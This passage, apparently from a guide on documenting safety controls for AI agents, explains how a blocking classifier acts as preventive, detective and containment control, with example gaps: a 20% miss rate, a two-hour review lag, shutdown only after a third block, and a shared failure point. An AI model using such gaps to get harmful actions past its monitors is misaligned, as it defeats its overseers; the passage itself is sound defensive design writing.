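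A description should cover each of a control's jobs separately. The classifier in this example would have three entries. As a preventive control, it acts before the action takes effect and may miss 20% of harmful actions. As a detective control, it depends on someone reading the report, so its response time could be two hours. As a containment control, it does nothing until the third block, and other harmful actions may have got through by then.

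Separate entries take longer to write and could make one control look like three. A buyer who counted them as independent layers would make the error that Bridges and colleagues have seen in chemical plants, where analysts modelled one safety system as two. If the classifier crashes, the shop loses the block, the report and the shutdown at the same time, so each entry should name the parts it shares with the others.
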